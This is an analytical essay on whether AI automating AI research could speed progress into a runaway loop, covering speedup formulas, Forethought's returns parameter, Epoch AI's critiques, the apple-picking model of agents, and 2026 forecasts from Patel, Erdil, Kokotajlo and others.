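Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a historical argument for directed design. He says every large-scale learning algorithm so far, from the perceptron to the Transformer, came from researchers who tried ideas, puzzled over the results and tried again. Blind search has sometimes set a few hyperparameters, but people did most of the design.

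The cases fit this claim fairly well. AutoML-Zero rediscovered backpropagation only when Real and colleagues limited the search to the operations backpropagation needs, and the searches that produced Primer and Lion started from human designs.

However, the historical record partly reflects what researchers chose to try, since they have probably put much more effort into thinking about learning algorithms than into searching blindly for them. It also doesn't show that a blind search with far more compute would fail. Evolution did find the learning algorithm of the human brain, and its instructions fit inside the genome. If the core of that algorithm is simple, a large enough search might find it again.

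People also designed the search spaces in most of the experiments. This suggests that the measured gains understate the value of design, because both sides of each comparison start after the most valuable step. On the uncertainty inequality, for example, reformulating the problem improved the bound about twenty times as much as searching within the old formulation had. But it also means that few of the experiments show an AI designing the search space. If AI can only search quickly within spaces that people have built, how fast people build them will still limit progress.

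There are early signs that AI can build good search spaces. In AgentNAS, a language model's designs beat evolutionary search that started from a standard network on four of five tasks. But agents recovered only 9.3% of human progress on the nanoGPT speedrun, and when Epoch AI tested whether AI could invent a training method, the best result was 15% of the human gain.

### From fewer trials to faster research

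Suppose researchers spend a share *f* of their time choosing and running small experiments, and better design makes that part *m* times as efficient. The rest takes as long as before, so research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*m*).

If half of research time goes to small experiments and those experiments become 100 times as efficient, research overall becomes 1.98 times as fast. The table shows the result for other shares of time.

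| Share of time spent on small experiments | 10 times as efficient | 100 times as efficient | Instant and free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.08 | 3.88 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

Unless the share of research that becomes more efficient is very high, it affects overall speed much more than the size of the efficiency gain does. At a share of 50%, the 121-fold gain from the 2020 challenge would make research 1.98 times as fast, about the same as a 100-fold gain.

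Large training runs are one reason the share stays below 100%. Training the most powerful models takes months, and a lab still has to do the final run, however well it chooses its small experiments. If a lab spends three months on small experiments and three on the final run, a hundredfold gain in the experiments shortens the cycle from six months to just over three.

The length of the final training run is not fixed, though. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the example of a lab whose training run takes two months and whose algorithms become 30 times as efficient. The lab could cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model.

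How much AI speeds up research also depends on whether it saves labour or trials. Saving trials is especially valuable when compute is scarce. Suppose a lab's GPUs can run 1,000 experiments a month. A million AI researchers with ordinary judgement would have many more ideas, but they could still test only 1,000 of them a month. A designer who needs a tenth as many trials could get the same results from 100 experiments and use the other 900 for something else.

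How much thinking can replace testing depends on the problem. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, argues that if the quality of each new idea is random, AI will not speed up innovation, because testing is the only way to learn which ideas are good. If good ideas follow a hidden pattern, AI could help a great deal. This is the no-free-lunch theorem applied to research, but real machine learning problems clearly have some structure.

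*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) applies similar reasoning to research in any field. In its model, the speed-up depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. These are hard to measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and largely omit generating and prioritizing ideas. It recommends that companies track how researchers divide their time and how compute is allocated, which would supply better values for the calculation above.

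METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which gives a rough check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Without AI, progress would then have been about 1.2 times the old rate. If progress is proportional to the research done, AI made research about 1.7 times as fast, and by the formula it must have removed at least 40% of the time that research would otherwise have taken.

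That figure is very uncertain. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Lorica notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent more complex work.

### One-off and compounding gains

A better search method can make research permanently faster without starting a feedback loop. If a new method doubles a lab's speed and nothing else changes, the lab makes ten years' worth of progress in five years, and the next ten years' worth also takes five. The gain compounds only if progress also improves the designer, so that the second ten years' worth takes less than five.

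Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear reactor, where *k* is the average number of further neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction grows if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. The first reactor's output doubled every two minutes with a *k* of only 1.0006. For AI, the counterpart of *k* is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

One reason to expect a value below 1 is that many searches give rapidly diminishing returns. If performance grows only with the logarithm of effort, an AI that reinvests its gains will soon stop improving noticeably. Random search behaves roughly like this, since going from a thousand trials to a million adds only 1.7 standard deviations to the expected best score. Directed search can do better, but it also gets harder as designers use up the easy improvements.

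Forethought's model compares these two forces after AI has automated all research on AI software, with computer hardware held fixed. Its key quantity is the returns parameter *r*, the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research on it doubles. If cumulative research quadruples while software quality increases eightfold, research has doubled twice and software quality three times, so *r* is 1.5.

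Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But better software also lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so the time for each doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and progress accelerates. Doublings take longer and progress fizzles out if *r* is less than 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

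| Returns (*r*) | Research needed compared with the previous doubling | Time needed compared with the previous doubling | Total time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | about 300 days |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | about 150 days |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | about 73 days |

With *r* at 3, the doublings get shorter so quickly that the formula predicts infinite progress within about 80 days. In reality, *r* would fall as software approached physical limits. Even with *r* at 0.7, software would become about 30 times as good in under a year, so progress could still be very fast for a while before it fizzled out.

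### Evidence for the returns parameter

Researchers can estimate *r* from past progress by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency. Forethought cites Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other areas are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

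Most of these figures measure only efficiency. Forethought raises its estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for new capabilities and for improvements made after a model's main training. It then lowers the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains happened while hardware was also growing. This range includes 1, so progress might or might not accelerate.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that such estimates rely on poor data and poor models. One common measure of research effort is the number of papers in a field, but progress often depends on ideas from elsewhere. Transformers, for example, use residual connections, which were inspired by work on computer vision. To measure output, researchers often have only an average growth rate, so they must assume that progress was steady.

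Fixed compute could reduce the returns more than Forethought assumes. Ho and Whitfill consider a standard economic formula in which research output is proportional to

*L*^(1/3) *K*^(2/3),

where *L* is the amount of research labour and *K* is the compute for experiments. With *K* fixed, a thousand times as many AI researchers would do only ten times as much research. This cuts the effective value of *r* to a third, so the estimate for image recognition falls from 1.4 to about 0.5. All of Epoch's estimates for AI software fall below 1.

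The exponents come from the share of OpenAI's research spending that goes to compute, and they may not apply when AI does the research. A designer who learned ten times as much from each experiment would effectively have ten times as much compute. The large savings in trials on small tuning problems show this is possible in principle. But a lab that already chooses its experiments well has less to gain than one that picks them at random.

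Using many researchers at once has limits too. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and experiments take time, so even infinitely many researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that an explosion is still likely after automation, but that its timing depends on how quickly technology improves our ability to use more research effort at once.

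### The apple-picking model

Forethought's model starts when AI can do all the research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) instead describes agents that can do only part of it. It compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly, while agents pick quickly and cheaply but reach only the low apples, a share λ of the total.

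Let *x* be the amount spent on people and *y* the amount spent on agents, and let *h* and *a* be the rates at which they find apples. The share of apples left on the tree is then

λe^(−*hx* − *ay*) + (1 − λ)e^(−*hx*).

The first part covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach.

For example, suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. Let *h* be 1 per million dollars. With $100,000, agents alone would pick 25% of the apples and people alone about 10%. With $1 million, agents would pick 40% and people 63%. The two do equally well at about $500,000, which is the expenditure horizon that METR later measured on the nanoGPT speedrun. Someone with $1 million would do best to spend about $180,000 on agents first and the rest on people.

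The model predicts that progress will jump with each new generation of agents and then stall. Running the same agent twice doesn't double the gain, because the first run has already found nearly all the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that agents in March 2026 could advance an optimization problem by about as much as a professional would in a week to a month before they stalled.

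*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) gives a related reason to expect a sudden stall. Agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. A lab may therefore get great value from agents while spending little on them, because further spending soon achieves nothing.

METR's agents plateaued early on the nanoGPT speedrun, which is consistent with this. On the optimizer track, however, Claude Fable 5 kept making progress for more than a week, suggesting that stronger models can get much further.

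Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves out several things that could make progress smoother or faster. Labs release new AI models often, and people use AI to speed up their own work. Human discoveries can bring more apples within an agent's reach, as when Claude Code built on Contra-Muon, a human contributor's optimizer. Their model also assumes that the chance of finding an apple doesn't depend on those already found. They acknowledge that this excludes directed search, in which one discovery helps locate the next.

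The model can still produce a runaway loop in a second version, where agents reach higher as the total number of apples picked increases. Progress sustains itself without people only if enough apples hang just above the agents' current reach. Suppose each new apple raises the agents' reach by 1 centimetre. If each extra centimetre brings two more apples within reach, growth accelerates, but if it brings only half an apple, growth dies out. This is the same kind of condition as *r* > 1, but it depends on how many improvements lie just beyond what agents can do now, which past averages may not show.

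According to Mowshowitz, METR's report on Anthropic found no strong diminishing returns or bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence against an imminent stall, but it doesn't refute the apple-picking model, because frequent new AI models could keep stalls from being noticed by bringing the next jump before progress visibly slows.

### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

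Ho and Whitfill argue that further statistical work on past data will add little, and that controlled experiments would be more useful. They propose three kinds:

- Train models with different combinations of algorithms and data to find out how much past progress came from better data. If most of it did, they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.
- Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. This would show how badly a shortage of compute limits progress.
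- Test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, compute may be less of a bottleneck.

Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have since run a version of the first experiment, combining training data from 2019 to 2026 with architectures from the same years. Patel (2026) reports in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that data explained more of the progress than architecture did. But he does not draw the conclusion that Ho and Whitfill suggested. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and better ways to generate synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can develop without expertise in other fields. If so, AI could automate this work too.

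Improvements found in small experiments sometimes carry over to large models. The gains from the ten-minute searches in *Auto-Research Arena* disappeared in longer training, but μTransfer's settings can carry over to larger models, and Muon has worked in very large ones. An improvement therefore seems more likely to transfer if its designer chose it with larger models in mind.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that only a few organizations have enough compute to test ideas at the largest scale. Experiments with today's researchers and agents also may not predict what happens after full automation. If agents stall because people must still do a few essential tasks, their returns could change suddenly once AI can do those tasks too.

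### Forecasts in November 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel also expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

METR's report is one reason for the change. Patel also cites figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the beginning of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

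Spending on agents shows how much researchers use them but doesn't measure how much they help. The Anthropic figure is more informative, but by the earlier formula, removing 26% of the work would make research only 1.35 times as fast. METR's central estimate can be right only if AI has also greatly sped up the work that people still lead.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Forethought and its critics disagree about whether it does. We would expect speed to double early in a runaway loop, but the doubling could equally be a one-off gain from automating half the work.

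Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. For software alone to drive such an explosion, AI systems would have to keep finding improvements over many orders of magnitude with fixed compute and roughly fixed data. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to call it likely.

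In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. He considers it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He thinks current weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data, would then disappear fairly quickly as progress accelerated. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities is not huge and that society needs a plan in either case.

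Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what AI can do.

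### Whether success in mathematics carries over

Progress in mathematics is central to Patel's change of mind. In 2024, models could solve almost no high-school competition problems. By autumn 2026, they had produced hundreds of important results, and one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel expects something similar in AI research because persistence and the ability to connect ideas from different areas help in both fields.

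These proofs are strong evidence that AI can direct a search. If a proof has 100 steps and each step has 20 plausible options, there are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, far too many for blind search. A model that proves a famous conjecture must therefore be very good at judging what to try next. But people usually chose the conjectures. Patel cites an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new areas of mathematics.

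Patel replies that this weakness matters less in AI research because mathematicians want to understand concepts, while AI companies mainly want a method that works. For example, Patel relays the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, because several of the ideas behind it were already known.

However, a combination of known ideas looks much easier to find in hindsight than it was at the time. Epoch AI's test with SDPO is a better check because the two original models had no access to the answer, and neither came close to matching it.

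Machine learning has one advantage over mathematics. A training run gives a graded score, so a search can build on partial progress, while a proof checker only accepts or rejects a complete proof.

However, the score takes much longer to obtain. In 88 hours, one GPU can finish about 1,050 five-minute training runs, but a data centre can't finish a run that takes three months. Scores are also noisy, so the best of many is partly luck, whereas a proof that passes the checker is correct however many attempts it took. An improvement in a small model may also disappear in a larger one.

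Someone also has to choose the score. Cindy Wu argues in response to Patel's essay that much of the work of building advanced AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can improve without cheating. Patel answers that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel adds that methods developed for one measure often help with others. The Transformer, for example, was built for translation but also works well for generating text and images.

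How well a model predicts unseen text is a good measure of its initial training. It is less useful for deciding which question to study or whether an experiment supports a conclusion, and Kirgis and colleagues found that agents were weak at both.

Success in mathematics should therefore carry over best to the parts of AI research where tests are quick and precise. GPU code is a good example, because a program can check the code's output and measure its speed within seconds. Cunningham and Shetty report that AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, and that another system wrote a GPU program used in protein-structure prediction that beat the best human version by more than 15%. They expect agents to have much more trouble improving initial training, because testing each new idea at full scale is slow and uses a lot of compute.
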